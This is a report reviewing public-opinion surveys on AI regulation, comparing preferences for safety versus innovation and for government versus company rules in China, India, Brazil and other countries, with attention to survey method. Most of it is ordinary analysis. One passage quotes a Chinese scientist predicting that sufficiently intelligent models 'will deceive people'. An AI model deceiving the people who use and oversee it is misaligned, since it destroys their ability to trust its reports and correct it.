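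Perceptions of AI's risks explain more. Across the whole sample, people preferred safety more strongly if they saw AI as a risk to society, found its consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them badly. Left–right ideology made little difference. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI, and people who expect little harm have less reason to give up innovation to prevent it. Some Chinese respondents may also have assumed that their government's rules would protect them whatever the stated aim, which would explain why they cared so much more about the choice between government and firms than about the aim.

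Brazil's slight lean toward self-regulation comes from the workplace proposals and does not appear in those on policing or warfare. This pattern fits better with a view that workplace rules are partly employers' business than with Lundgren and Tallberg's suggestion that people turn to private bodies where the state is less able to govern complex technology. A weak state would be a problem in policing too. Across all seven countries, respondents had no clear preference between government and firms for the workplace, but preferred government by 5 points in policing and 3 in warfare.

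The near-tie between national and international rules in the United States could mean that Americans are indifferent or that they dislike both options. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an option, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business, even though most respondents rated American leadership in AI as important. The question was about who should run AI rather than who should regulate it, but the answers suggest that some Americans want an arrangement that Lundgren and Tallberg's two options left out.

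Chinese respondents preferred national rules, most strongly in warfare, but they were not necessarily against international agreements. In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv asked 45,135 people in six countries, including China, to choose between international agreements on AI in the summer of 2024. On average, respondents wanted as many countries as possible to take part, and people across the six countries preferred the United Nations to lead. Every option in that experiment was international, so someone who preferred national rules could still choose the treaty they found least bad.

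### The Chinese sample and the translation

University graduates make up a far larger share of the Chinese sample than of China's population, even after weighting. Of the 2,036 respondents, 46% had a university degree or expected to get one. Dynata weighted the answers by education, but no Chinese respondent received a weight below 0.75, so this group must still make up at least a third of the weighted sample (0.75 × 46% = 34.5%).

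This imbalance could affect the results. Lundgren and Tallberg defined an elite as people with a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, and compared them with people who had none of the three. Across the seven countries, the elite's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker and its preference for government was 8.6 points stronger. If graduates in China differ from other Chinese in the same way, a more representative sample would lean more toward safety and less toward government. However, high incomes were most common among the Indian and Chinese respondents, so part of the difference between the two groups may be a difference between countries.

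Respondents in an authoritarian state may also have favored government over firms out of caution, although Clayton and colleagues cite research showing that people are less likely to give socially acceptable answers in conjoint experiments than when asked directly.

Lundgren and Tallberg wrote the questionnaire in English, and professional translators translated it into each country's official language or languages. The study's supplement reproduces only the English text, so it doesn't show how they translated "people's safety against AI harms". The usual Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so a Chinese respondent could have thought of public order or national security where a British one thought of accidents. But *suraksha* in Hindi and *Sicherheit* in German also cover both meanings, and Germans preferred safety by 21 points. This ambiguity alone is therefore unlikely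 to explain the weak preferences in China and India.

### Is policy out of line with what people want?

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that AI governance is "systematically misaligned with citizen demand". They describe the American approach as innovation first, led by companies and national in scope. That combination was the least popular of the eight possible. They judge the European Union's approach closest to what respondents preferred, with China's mix of fast innovation and state control in between. They registered their main hypotheses before seeing the data, which guards against choosing tests to fit the results, but they added the comparison with real policies afterwards.

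The conclusion holds for the United States on the aim, since Americans preferred safety to innovation by 17 points, more than sampling error can explain. The mismatch on who makes the rules is slight, because Americans chose government proposals about 51% of the time and company proposals 49%. There is no mismatch on the level, since they had no clear preference. American policy has also changed since the fieldwork. In 2026 the government set up a voluntary process for assessing frontier models, issued a directive to Anthropic and signed the September accord, so "self-regulation by companies" describes American policy less well than it did in December 2025.

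The conclusion is hardest to defend for China. Lundgren and Tallberg find China's approach out of line on the level and partly on the aim, but they compare it with the average of all seven countries. Chinese respondents preferred national rules made by the government and had no clear preference on the aim, so a state-led national policy matches their choices well. If there is a mismatch, it may be that the Chinese government favors global rules more than the public does. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American research institute concerned with AI risk, quotes Premier Li Qiang calling in July 2025 for a global framework on AI "as soon as possible".

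Lundgren and Tallberg base the good match between European policy and European opinion on samples from Germany and Britain, and Germany is the only EU member among the seven countries. They also count the EU's AI Act as international, but a German could just as well regard it as domestic law, since the experiment described international rules as "agreed internationally by many countries".

Governments have taken some steps toward international rules since the survey. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, committed to shared rules on protecting children from AI in place of separate national ones. The United Nations held a global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July. Neither creates binding rules for frontier models, but both are now relevant to any claim that policy ignores a public wish for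 cooperation.

### Safety without a price

The experiment made people give up one aim to get the other, so it was more demanding than asking whether AI needs rules. But it did not mention specific drawbacks of safety rules, such as the possibility that they might delay a useful product by a year or raise its cost. Before each set of proposals, respondents read that innovation could mean growth or military advantage, but the proposals offered only "technological innovation in AI", while the safety option mentioned harm to people. When Google's survey linked innovation to science and medicine, innovation was the more popular choice in most countries.

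In Gallego and Kuo's 2024 surveys for *Preferences over AI Regulation*, which included China, mentioning the costs of regulation lowered support for it more than any other argument did in most policy areas. The safety lead in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment would therefore probably shrink if the proposals stated a cost, but the lead is more than 20 points in Britain and Germany, so it would take a large drop to eliminate it there.

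It is also unclear what kind of safety people had in mind. The risks described were lost jobs in the text about the workplace, bias and privacy violations in the one about policing, and arms races and machines acting without human responsibility in the one about warfare. A respondent who chose safety in all three may have wanted to protect jobs, limit facial recognition and keep soldiers in charge of drones. None of these aims requires testing a frontier model before release. The proposals also included only governments and the companies themselves as rule-makers, not an independent body.

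People can want military AI to be safe without opposing its use in war. A month later, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany, Britain and the United States, for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). Respondents were open to many military uses, but in every country they gave the least support to fully autonomous lethal force. People who saw more risk in AI were, if anything, more supportive of its military use, possibly because they thought their own side could not risk going without it. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people who saw more risk in AI had the strongest preference for safety. Worry about AI can lead the same person to want both stricter rules for it and an army that has it.

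## China: optimism about AI and support for regulating it

In the seven-country experiment, Chinese respondents had the weakest preference for safety over innovation and the strongest preference for rules written by government. Other surveys find a similar mix of confidence in AI and support for state control of it. These surveys are few, and most reached people online, so much less is known about rural China and people who rarely use the internet.

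### How much people trust AI

The public relations firm Edelman surveyed 1,000 people online in each of five countries in October 2025 (Edelman, 2025). In China, 87% of respondents trusted AI, compared with 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States. Trust hardly varied with age in China, whereas in Britain it fell from 59% among people under 35 to 18% among those aged 55 and over.

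The 87% includes people with only mild trust in AI, because Edelman counted any rating of 6 or higher on a scale from 1 to 9. Edelman also asked how respondents felt about the growing use of AI. In China, 54% were enthusiastic or passionate and 10% were hesitant or resistant, compared with 17% and 49% in the United States. At least 33% of the Chinese sample therefore trusted AI without being enthusiastic about its growing use.

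Some of the trust may come from a habit of giving high ratings. Edelman also asked whom people trusted to tell the truth about generative AI. In China, all 11 groups scored between 80% and 88%, and online influencers (84%) did almost as well as scientists who study AI (87%). Americans' trust in the same groups ranged from 27% to 71%, with the scientists 26 points ahead of the influencers. Chinese respondents may really believe influencers, but a tendency to rate everything favorably is a simpler explanation, and it would raise the figure for AI too. Westcott's *The AI Trust Imperative* reports that Edelman's main survey for 2025 put Chinese trust in AI at 72%, which is still more than twice the American figure in the October poll.

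*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, found that only 10% of Chinese respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. Even so, 67% were concerned about negative outcomes, and 51% had experienced or observed some.

Worry was growing before these surveys. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, questioned 4,000 internet users in 20 cities in July 2019 and 5,000 in July 2023. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Cognition and Empowerment*, converted their agreement with various statements into scores out of 100. The score for "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points, while the score for optimism about AI fell. Because the scores are averages, many people may have become a little more worried, or a smaller number much more worried. Yang and Zhang do not report a question on regulation.

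### Support for rules without support for a pause

The most detailed Chinese survey on AI policy covers students at the country's two most prestigious universities. Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. They recruited them through online message boards open only to current students and paid each a small sum.

Eighty percent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and 85% agreed that "AI should be regulated by the Chinese government", while 6% disagreed. At least 65% must have agreed with both statements. These results can't be generalized to the whole population, but many of the students will probably go on to influential jobs.

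The agree–disagree question about regulation mentioned no agency, rule or drawback. Corvino and Li compare the result with American polls from 2022 and 2023, in which support for regulation ranged from 55% to 82%. The lowest figure came from a question about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the government regulates drugs and medical devices. Chinese support might also have been lower if the students had been asked about a particular regulator.

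Pausing the development of large-scale AI systems worldwide for at least six months was much less popular, with 35% of the students in favor and 43% against. American adults had supported a similar pause by 51% to 25% in one 2023 poll and by about 60% to 20% in others. The gap partly reflects the difference between students and the general public, and the American polls took place soon after the open letter that proposed the pause, when it was in the news.

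The students were also less afraid of extreme outcomes. Only 17% were worried that AI could threaten the human race, and 64% were not. But they were more worried than Americans about AI's effects on their daily lives. On a question that Corvino and Li copied from an American survey, 49% of the students worried little or not at all about these effects, compared with 72% of American adults.

An earlier Chinese survey found the same split between opinions on rules and opinions on a pause, among people who knew much more about AI than most. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports an anonymous online survey of 566 people, taken in the week after the open letter appeared. Respondents included researchers who built large AI models, other AI specialists, and people in fields such as medicine, psychology and the humanities.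 Before the survey, 92% already knew about "giant AI models", so the sample does not represent the Chinese public.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27% |
| Pause all research on large models for six months | 6% |
| Do not support a pause | 31% |
| Do not believe a pause would be effective | 30% |
| Support a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework | 91% |

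The first four rows are from one question and the last row is from another. Even among those who opposed the pause, 83% wanted the framework. Recruitment probably did not bias the sample against a pause. The lead author, Yi Zeng, had signed a call for one, as MIRI notes, and people in his professional circle may have been more likely than others to take part.

It is easy to read too much into the 91% figure. The question concerned a framework for "every large AI model used in social services", but did not specify what the framework would require, who would write it or who would check compliance. A company's own code of ethics might qualify. The question also applied to models in use, so it does not measure support for tests before release or limits on training. Still, 81% of people who worked on large models supported the framework, even though they had the most to lose from strict rules.

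The KPMG survey, whose Chinese sample was not limited to students or specialists, found less support for regulation. In China, 63% thought AI regulation was required, compared with the worldwide figure of 70% in KPMG's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The difference was larger on whether current safeguards were sufficient. In China, 69% thought they were, compared with 43% worldwide, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, a summary of the same research.

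At least 32% of the Chinese sample must have thought both that regulation was required and that the existing safeguards were enough. For these people, supporting regulation probably means approving of what the government already does. Corvino and Li note that China began regulating AI in 2021, earlier than most countries. Yet only 49% of KPMG's Chinese respondents were aware of any AI laws or policies in their country, so at least 20% judged the safeguards sufficient without knowing of any such laws or policies. They seem to have assumed that somebody was regulating AI.

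### Human control over weapons in China and Taiwan

Neither the students nor KPMG's respondents were asked how much human control over AI they wanted. Jungherr and colleagues asked about human control over AI in weapons in a nine-country survey that included Taiwan, which allows a comparison with a Chinese-speaking democracy. Ipsos interviewed 1,000 internet users in each country between late January and early March 2026. On scales from 1 to 7, respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were and how far they agreed with statements about AI. The table gives the average ratings.

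| Item | China | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate: AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | 5.41 | 5.38 | 4.85 |
| Appropriate: a defense system destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.98 | 5.06 | 4.31 |
| Agree: machines should never decide over life and death without human control | 5.49 | 5.71 | 6.05 |
| Agree: we risk losing control over our lives as AI takes over decisions | 4.20 | 5.11 | 5.27 |
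| Agree: unchecked AI development could threaten humanity's existence | 4.89 | 5.33 | 5.59 |

On average, Chinese respondents agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions alone, and they rated the fully autonomous weapon lowest of the six uses. But they agreed less firmly with that principle than respondents in any of the other eight countries, and their average rating for the weapon was above 4, the middle of the scale. Many people in China must have endorsed the principle and also accepted a weapon that violates it. Describing the weapon as a defense system probably made it more acceptable.

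Taiwan's answers on the military items resemble China's much more than those of the United States, perhaps because both populations feel that they face a powerful enemy or use rating scales in similar ways. But on loss of control, Taiwan's average is almost a full point above China's and close to the American average. The language and culture the two share therefore do not explain why Chinese respondents are so relaxed about losing control to AI. China's political system might explain it, by affecting what the media report or what people feel able to say, but Taiwan differs from China in many other ways too.

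Jungherr and colleagues caution that the averages are only roughly comparable across countries. Chinese respondents agreed more than anyone else that AI helps political parties communicate with voters (5.04, against 4.25 in the United States), although China has no competitive national elections. Some may have been thinking of other countries, but others were probably agreeing with whatever they read, which would make the averages less comparable. Chinese respondents were also the least likely to answer "cannot assess". Only 7% chose it for all the military items, compared with 29% in France.

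### Why optimism and support for regulation go together

Corvino and Li find the students' views unusual because, they say, people who are optimistic about AI generally want less regulation. YouGov's results for Western countries, especially Spain, do not fit that pattern. China's combination of optimism and support for regulation is therefore less puzzling than it looks, and the main thing to explain is why both figures are so high.

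Trust in the state may help explain why people in China are optimistic about AI and also support regulating it. The Chinese government both promotes and regulates AI, so people who trust the government need not expect regulation to hold the technology back. In the nine-country survey, Chinese respondents rated their own country 6.17 out of 7 on average for behaving responsibly in the world, while Americans rated theirs 4.64. The large share of people in China who consider current safeguards sufficient also fits this explanation. Edelman's poll can't be used to test it, because the firm left government leaders and regulators off the list of trusted voices in China.

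However, trust in the state may be part of a broader trust in institutions. Edelman asked whether people were comfortable with how employers, businesses, the media and the government use AI. Depending on the institution, 66% to 77% of people in China were comfortable, compared with 17% to 46% in the United States. People who trust companies this much have less reason to want them regulated, so general trust explains the optimism better than it explains the demand for rules.

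**Experience of useful AI.** According to KPMG, 93% of Chinese employees use AI at work, compared with 58% worldwide, and 82% of Chinese respondents had experienced or observed benefits from AI. Edelman's *Familiarity Breeds Trust in AI* argues that hands-on experience builds trust fastest. In the four other countries Edelman polled, people whom AI had helped to understand complex ideas were 36 to 45 points more likely to trust it than people who had noticed no effect. But people who already trust AI are also more likely to try it and find it helpful, so this difference overstates the effect of experience. And although about 60% of employees in both Brazil and China used AI every week, trust in AI was 20 points lower in Brazil.

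Experience could also create a demand for rules, since 62% of the Chinese respondents in KPMG's survey had come across inaccurate results from AI.

Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* attributes the same enthusiasm to a fear of being left behind. More than 24 million workers in state industries had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, while other people grew rich from the same reforms. The essay argues that this taught Chinese society to treat every big change as the last bus, which people must catch or be left behind for good. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. On this view, a respondent who calls AI beneficial may mean that ignoring it is too risky, and researchers cannot distinguish that from liking AI with ordinary survey questions.

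The evidence is mixed on whether people in China fear being left behind by new technology. In the Academy of Social Sciences surveys, agreement with "I am anxious about not keeping up with technological development" rose significantly between 2019 and 2023. But when Edelman asked people to choose between two predictions, only 26% in China expected people like them to be left behind by generative AI, compared with 54% in the United States. Fear of missing out may explain why many Chinese people rushed to adopt AI, but most of them now seem to expect to gain from it.

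**Preference falsification.** Some respondents may have given an acceptable answer instead of their real opinion, out of caution or fear. This could inflate both reported optimism and reported support for regulation, because the government favors both AI development and state control of it. Corvino and Li raise this problem themselves. Their questionnaire was anonymous, but students had to give an ID from the messaging service WeChat to collect their payment, and disagreeing that the Chinese government should regulate AI could look like criticism of the government. In an online discussion of *Survey*, one of its authors recalled that the students they met did not seem worried about taking part and were mostly amused.

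Other answers suggest that the students were not simply repeating official views. They ranked surveillance and loss of privacy first among the risks of AI, even though the Chinese government has invested heavily in surveillance. In the Academy's surveys, people told a state institute that they worried about AI, and agreement that Chinese AI was among the best in the world fell by about 10 points. Caution is more likely to have affected answers to questions that mention the government than answers to questions about the technology.

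### What list experiments reveal

Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how common a sensitive opinion is without learning what any one person thinks. They divide respondents at random into two groups. The first group sees, for example, four harmless statements, and each person reports how many they agree with, but not which ones. The second group does the same with those four statements plus the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, the difference of 0.6 means that about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement. Only people in the second group who agree with all five statements or none reveal their opinion on the sensitive one.

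The method is imprecise. With 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of about 1), the margin of error is roughly ±9 points, three times the margin for a direct question put to 1,000 people. Respondents can also miscount or hurry through a longer list.

In 2019, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg reported that support for China's regime in an online survey was about 25 percentage points lower in list experiments than in answers to direct questions. In a later study by Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues, more than 90% of respondents approved of the Communist Party when asked directly, but its estimated support in list experiments was between 50% and 70%.

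These results are a strong reason to distrust very high approval of the Party in ordinary surveys, but they do not easily apply to AI, which is a much safer subject to discuss. Even if a quarter of all respondents had hidden their views, support for government regulation among the students would still be 60%, and trust in AI in Edelman's poll would be 62%, nearly twice the American figure. Preference falsification probably accounts for some of the reported support and trust in China, but not most of it. A list experiment with the statement "The government should regulate AI" would show how much it inflates support for regulation.

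### Regulation by the party-state

Even a sincere answer in favor of regulation can mean something different in China. Since August 2023, Chinese law has required generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and has banned output that incites people to overthrow the political system. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment, in practice before they launch. Officials use this pre-release testing partly to check whether a chatbot will discuss forbidden subjects. A Chinese respondent who supports safety rules might have in mind tests for dangerous abilities, censorship or both, and none of these surveys asked which.

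In KPMG's survey, 86% of Chinese respondents wanted laws and action against AI-generated misinformation, while 63% thought AI regulation was required. Seventy percent were unsure whether they could trust what they saw online. Fraud is one likely reason. The most closely followed of the recent AI news stories that the Academy of Social Sciences listed in 2023 was about criminals using AI for telecom fraud. But a law against misinformation also lets the government decide what counts as false. Chinese courts and newspapers have little power to challenge its decisions, so people who only want protection from fake videos could end up supporting the suppression of accurate news.

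In China, AI "safety" means more than censorship. MIRI reports that China set up an AI safety institute, CnAISDA, in 2025, and that three prominent scientists among its leaders have warned about the deadly potential of superhuman AI. One of them, Andrew Yao, said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI collected such statements to show that cooperation with China is possible, so its selection is favorable. The views of leading scientists are also not evidence of what the public wants. But the statements do show that a Chinese regulator could test for the same dangers as an American or British one.

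State regulation also offers little protection against surveillance, the danger the students ranked first. A regulator can stop a company from collecting personal data, but it is unlikely to stop its own government's security services. The 85% who wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI must have included many who feared surveillance, but the students were not asked whether they wanted limits on the state's own use of AI.

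According to KPMG, people in China expect industry, the government and an independent regulator to share responsibility for AI. The Chinese state can readily provide oversight that AI companies do not control, but a regulator independent of the Communist Party is not possible under the present system. Respondents who ask for an "independent" regulator may mean only that the companies should not supervise themselves.

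## Emerging economies: enthusiasm for AI and demand for rules

People in India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa and Mexico are also keener on AI than most Europeans and North Americans. It is less clear whether they want it regulated as much as people in China do, because the surveys disagree, most reach only people who are online, and few ask about specific rules.

### Is regulation needed, and is there enough already?

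KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and January 2025. They used the International Monetary Fund's classification to group 17 of the countries, including India, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa, as emerging economies.

Across all 47 countries, 70% of respondents thought AI regulation was needed, 17% thought it was not, and 13% were unsure. India was the only country without a majority for regulation, at 48%. Elsewhere the share ranged from 57% in the United Arab Emirates to 86% in Finland, so at least 57% of Nigerians wanted regulation. Since 74% of Nigerians thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks for them personally, at least 31% of the Nigerian sample must have held both views. In India, where 55% thought the benefits were greater, the minimum overlap was only 3%.

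Emerging and advanced economies differ more clearly in how they judge existing rules.

| View | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Current regulation and safeguards are sufficient | 55% | 37% |
| There is too much AI regulation | 38% | 20% |
| There is not too much AI regulation | 32% | 45% |
| Trust AI systems | 57% | 39% |
| Have at least moderate confidence in big technology companies' use of AI | 84% | 64% |
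| Are at least moderately concerned about the risks | 78% | 79% |

The 55% average is high in large part because of six countries (India, Nigeria, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt), where between 67% and 73% of respondents considered the safeguards sufficient. The other eleven emerging economies average 47%, still 10 points above the advanced economies.

These figures show that people in emerging economies are more satisfied with their safeguards than people in advanced economies, which is evidence against the idea that they want rules because they have little protection now. KPMG notes that in some countries the consumer and privacy laws that could cover AI are missing or weakly enforced. But many people in emerging economies can't be judging the actual laws, since fewer than half of Indians and Nigerians knew of any law or policy on AI in their country. Experience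 of harm is a more plausible source of the demand for rules. In emerging economies, 46% had experienced or observed job losses due to AI, compared with 34% in advanced economies.

The last row of the table shows that people in emerging economies are keen on AI despite being about as worried about it as people elsewhere. They expect more benefits from it.

The survey is less informative about particular safety practices, because its questions covered AI in general, generative AI, and the use of AI in healthcare and human resources. A Nigerian who wanted regulation may have been thinking of hospital software or a hiring tool. When asked who should regulate AI, 76% of all respondents wanted international law, 69% wanted their government or existing regulators, and 64% wanted a dedicated independent regulator. But 65% also wanted the industry to regulate AI, so respondents were mostly endorsing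 every option they were given.

Respondents also rated eight measures that might make them more willing to trust an AI system. The right to keep their data out of the system came first, at 86%, and assurance by an independent third party came last, at 74%, eight points below the next measure. People in these 47 countries find outside checks reassuring, but less so than protections they can use themselves. However, someone can find an outside check reassuring without wanting a law that requires it.

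### Brazil and South Africa: who decides that AI is safe

A smaller online survey included more direct questions about the government's role. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, ran it with the research firm Glocalities in April 2025. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports the answers of 6,961 people in Brazil, South Africa, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States.

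Respondents said how far they agreed with six statements about regulation. Despite the title, they did not have to choose between lighter rules and more innovation. In all six countries, people generally disagreed that technology companies should be free to develop AI without government restrictions. They wanted the government to decide when AI is safe or unsafe, and only high-risk systems to be regulated.

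The rejection of unrestricted development is the most reliable of these results, because any tendency among respondents to agree with survey statements would have reduced it. It also fits the clear preference for safety over innovation that Lundgren and Tallberg found in Brazil and South Africa.

Support for letting the government decide what is safe comes close to support for a power to block a release. But the statement did not cover when officials would decide, whether they would test anything first, or what would happen to a system they judged unsafe. It is also unclear which systems a law limited to high-risk AI would cover. One such law might include frontier models but not most office software, while another might include medical devices but not chatbots. AlgoSoc notes that many respondents were ambivalent about these choices.

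Respondents also picked three aspects of life that AI regulation should protect. Human rights came first in every country. Brazilians and South Africans ranked economic well-being above national security, while Danes and Dutch people did the opposite. Technological innovation was among the more popular choices in South Africa, Japan and the United States. South Africans who chose it evidently see good rules as a way to support innovation, so a question that made them choose between rules and innovation would misrepresent their views.

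### Hope for growth and jobs

In Public First's June 2026 poll, Nigerians were the most positive about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. GZERO Media links this optimism to hopes that AI will drive economic growth and create opportunities. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* also found more excitement in Asia and Latin America than in Europe and North America.

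Positive feelings about AI extend beyond emerging economies. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI. In 25 countries, most adults who were aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. This result excludes people who had not heard of AI, who may be numerous in poorer countries.

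None of these results is about rules. Ipsos's autumn 2025 survey for Google is more useful here because it asked the same people how they felt about AI, what they expected from it, and whether they favored innovation or protecting industries through regulation.

| Country | More excited than concerned about AI | AI at work will create jobs and help workers | Protecting industries matters more than innovation |
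|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 80% | 73% | 29% |
| India | 69% | 63% | 54% |
| Mexico | 69% | 64% | 34% |
| South Africa | 65% | 45% | 53% |
| Brazil | 61% | 59% | 38% |
| United States | 33% | 29% | 44% |

Enthusiasm for AI poorly predicts the choice in the last column. Indians and Mexicans were equally excited, but Indians were 20 points more likely to choose protection. Expectations about jobs predict the choice somewhat better. Nigerians were the most hopeful about work and the least interested in protecting industries, while most South Africans expected AI to eliminate jobs and a small majority chose protection.

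India and the United States do not fit this pattern. Most Indians expected AI to create jobs, yet Indians chose protection more often than people in any of the other 20 countries. They may want protection for their own jobs even if they believe AI will create jobs overall. In India, 31% expected to have to find work in an entirely new industry or role within five years, the highest share in the survey and almost twice the average of 16%.

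Hope for economic growth helps explain the enthusiasm. In Nigeria, 78% expected AI to improve the economy within five years, as did between 50% and 54% in the other four emerging economies in the table, compared with 30% in the United States. Some richer countries were also hopeful, with 68% in South Korea and 57% in Japan expecting an improvement.

The same hope could make people impatient with rules. Nearly half of South Africans (49%) thought their country's limits on AI would prevent its economy from benefiting, the highest share in any country surveyed. A slight majority still chose protecting industries, perhaps because they cared more about the jobs they feared losing than about growth they might not share in.

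### India across the surveys

India has the lowest demand for regulation in one survey and the highest in another. The table compares the main results. The second figure on trust comes from the Ipsos AI Monitor, as Stanford HAI reports it.

| Source | View | India |
|---|---|---|
| Poushter and colleagues | Have heard or read a lot about AI | 14% |
| Poushter and colleagues | Trust India to regulate AI effectively | 89% |
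| Stanford HAI | Trust the government to regulate AI responsibly | 65% |
| KPMG | AI regulation is needed | 48% |
| KPMG | Current safeguards are sufficient | 73% |
| Ipsos, for Google | Protecting industries matters more than innovation | 54% |
| Ipsos, for Google | India's limits on AI will keep its economy from benefiting | 33% |

Across the surveys, Indians trust their government on AI. In the Google survey, 79% agreed that the government was doing a good job of using AI to serve citizens. People with this much trust may see little need for further rules because they assume the government is already dealing with the problem.

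The 48% and 54% figures on demand for rules come from different questions. People may want to shield industries from disruption without thinking that generative AI or hospital software needs regulating. The way respondents had to answer probably affected the figures too.

KPMG presents the statement in its survey as "Regulation of AI is needed", but respondents probably saw the opposite. For the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, KPMG reports that 71% wanted regulation in 2024 and that the average answer was 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. If 71% had agreed by choosing 5 or higher, the average would have been at least 3.8, even if everyone else had chosen 1 (0.71 × 5 + 0.29 × 1). An average of 2.6 makes sense only if most people disagreed with a negative statement. Dreksler and colleagues quote the wording "AI regulation is not needed" from an international survey of October 2022, in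 which 71% disagreed.

If Indian respondents saw this wording too, people who tend to agree with any statement were counted as opponents of regulation. That tendency would also have raised the share who found the safeguards sufficient (73%) and would help explain why most Indians in the survey agreed that there was too much AI regulation. Respondents to the Google survey could not agree with everything, because they had to pick one of two statements. Only a third chose the one about harmful limits, and support for regulation was higher there.

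Another result from the Google survey suggests the same habit, though less clearly. In India, 46% thought AI was very or extremely likely to destroy humanity by 2050, and 52% thought it was very or extremely likely to create such abundance that people could live off its benefits. In Nigeria, where people were even more enthusiastic about AI, the figures were much further apart, at 23% and 58%. But Indians did not rate everything highly. Their average concern about criminals and other bad actors using AI was 6.7 out of 10, the lowest of the 21 countries.

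A habit of agreeing cannot fully explain the 48% either. Lundgren and Tallberg used a positive statement, that AI requires regulation, and India still had the lowest average agreement of their seven countries. Inattention may have contributed to the low average, since more than half of their Indian respondents failed an attention check. Random answers to a 7-point question would favor regulation only 43% of the time, because three of the seven options count as support.

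The 48% in the KPMG survey therefore probably understates demand for rules in India, though it may still be weaker there than in most countries.

### The people online surveys miss

All the Indian results on whether rules are needed come from online surveys. Poushter and colleagues interviewed people face to face in India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil and Mexico in early 2025, so their samples include people who are rarely or never online. Only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States.

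The Google survey sampled a very different group of Indians, of whom 83% had used generative AI in the past year and 39% said they knew a lot about AI. Among Americans, whom Ipsos recruited at random, 40% had used generative AI. Indians are unlikely to use it twice as much as Americans when so few have heard much about AI. Some of the growth in use came after Pew's interviews, but the gap is too large for a few months to explain. The online results describe Indians who are online, who will shape the market for AI but don't represent the whole electorate well.

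Surveys differ on how enthusiastic Brazilians are about AI. In Pew's survey, Poushter and colleagues found that about half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, while only 38% leaned towards concern in the Google survey. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, whereas the Google survey made them lean one way. Pew's middle option should reduce the share who are mainly concerned, so it cannot explain why Pew's figure is higher. The Google question also mentioned AI's "possibilities" and "risks", but the main reason for the gap is probably that the surveys interviewed different kinds of people. Online surveys like Google's are likely to overstate how keen Brazilians are on AI.

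The two results are easier to reconcile if many people have mixed feelings. When Gallup tested a question about whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried, participants resisted the choice, and one in India answered that she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". In Brazil, 75% of KPMG's respondents felt worried about AI, but a majority in the Google survey were more excited than concerned. When feelings are mixed, a small change in the question or the sample can change whether a survey finds more excitement or more worry.

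It is less clear whether online surveys overstate or understate the demand for rules. In Pew's survey, people with less education were generally more concerned about AI, which could make them more likely to support regulation. But they had heard less about it, so many may have no opinion on how to regulate it. They may also trust the government more, which could help explain why trust in India's regulation of AI was 24 points higher in Pew's interviews than in the online AI Monitor. Some of that gap could also arise because people were reluctant to criticise the government in front of an interviewer, or because Pew asked about trust in the country rather than the government. In Indonesia, however, the two surveys almost matched, at 74% and 76%.

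For Indonesia and Kenya, even the online evidence on rules is thin. Neither country took part in the KPMG, AlgoSoc or Google surveys. Indonesians are among the people most excited about AI in the AI Monitor, but its questions covered disclosure, not safety rules. Pew asked Kenyans whom they trusted to regulate AI, but not whether they wanted more regulation. Because so few Kenyans have heard much about AI, a poll on testing frontier models would first have to explain what these models are, and the explanation could strongly influence the answers.

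## Citizens' forums: opinions before and after discussion

Some researchers explain AI to people before asking for their opinion, partly because people who answer ordinary polls may never have thought about the question. This also lets the researchers test whether people still support oversight after hearing the arguments against it.

### Support for testing after arguments on both sides

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland briefs people through the questionnaire itself, without any discussion. For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it surveyed 1,202 American adults from opt-in panels between 30 July and 7 August 2025. The questionnaire described a proposal to test new AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. The government, or an independent body it had verified, would run the tests, and a program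 that failed would not be approved for general use.

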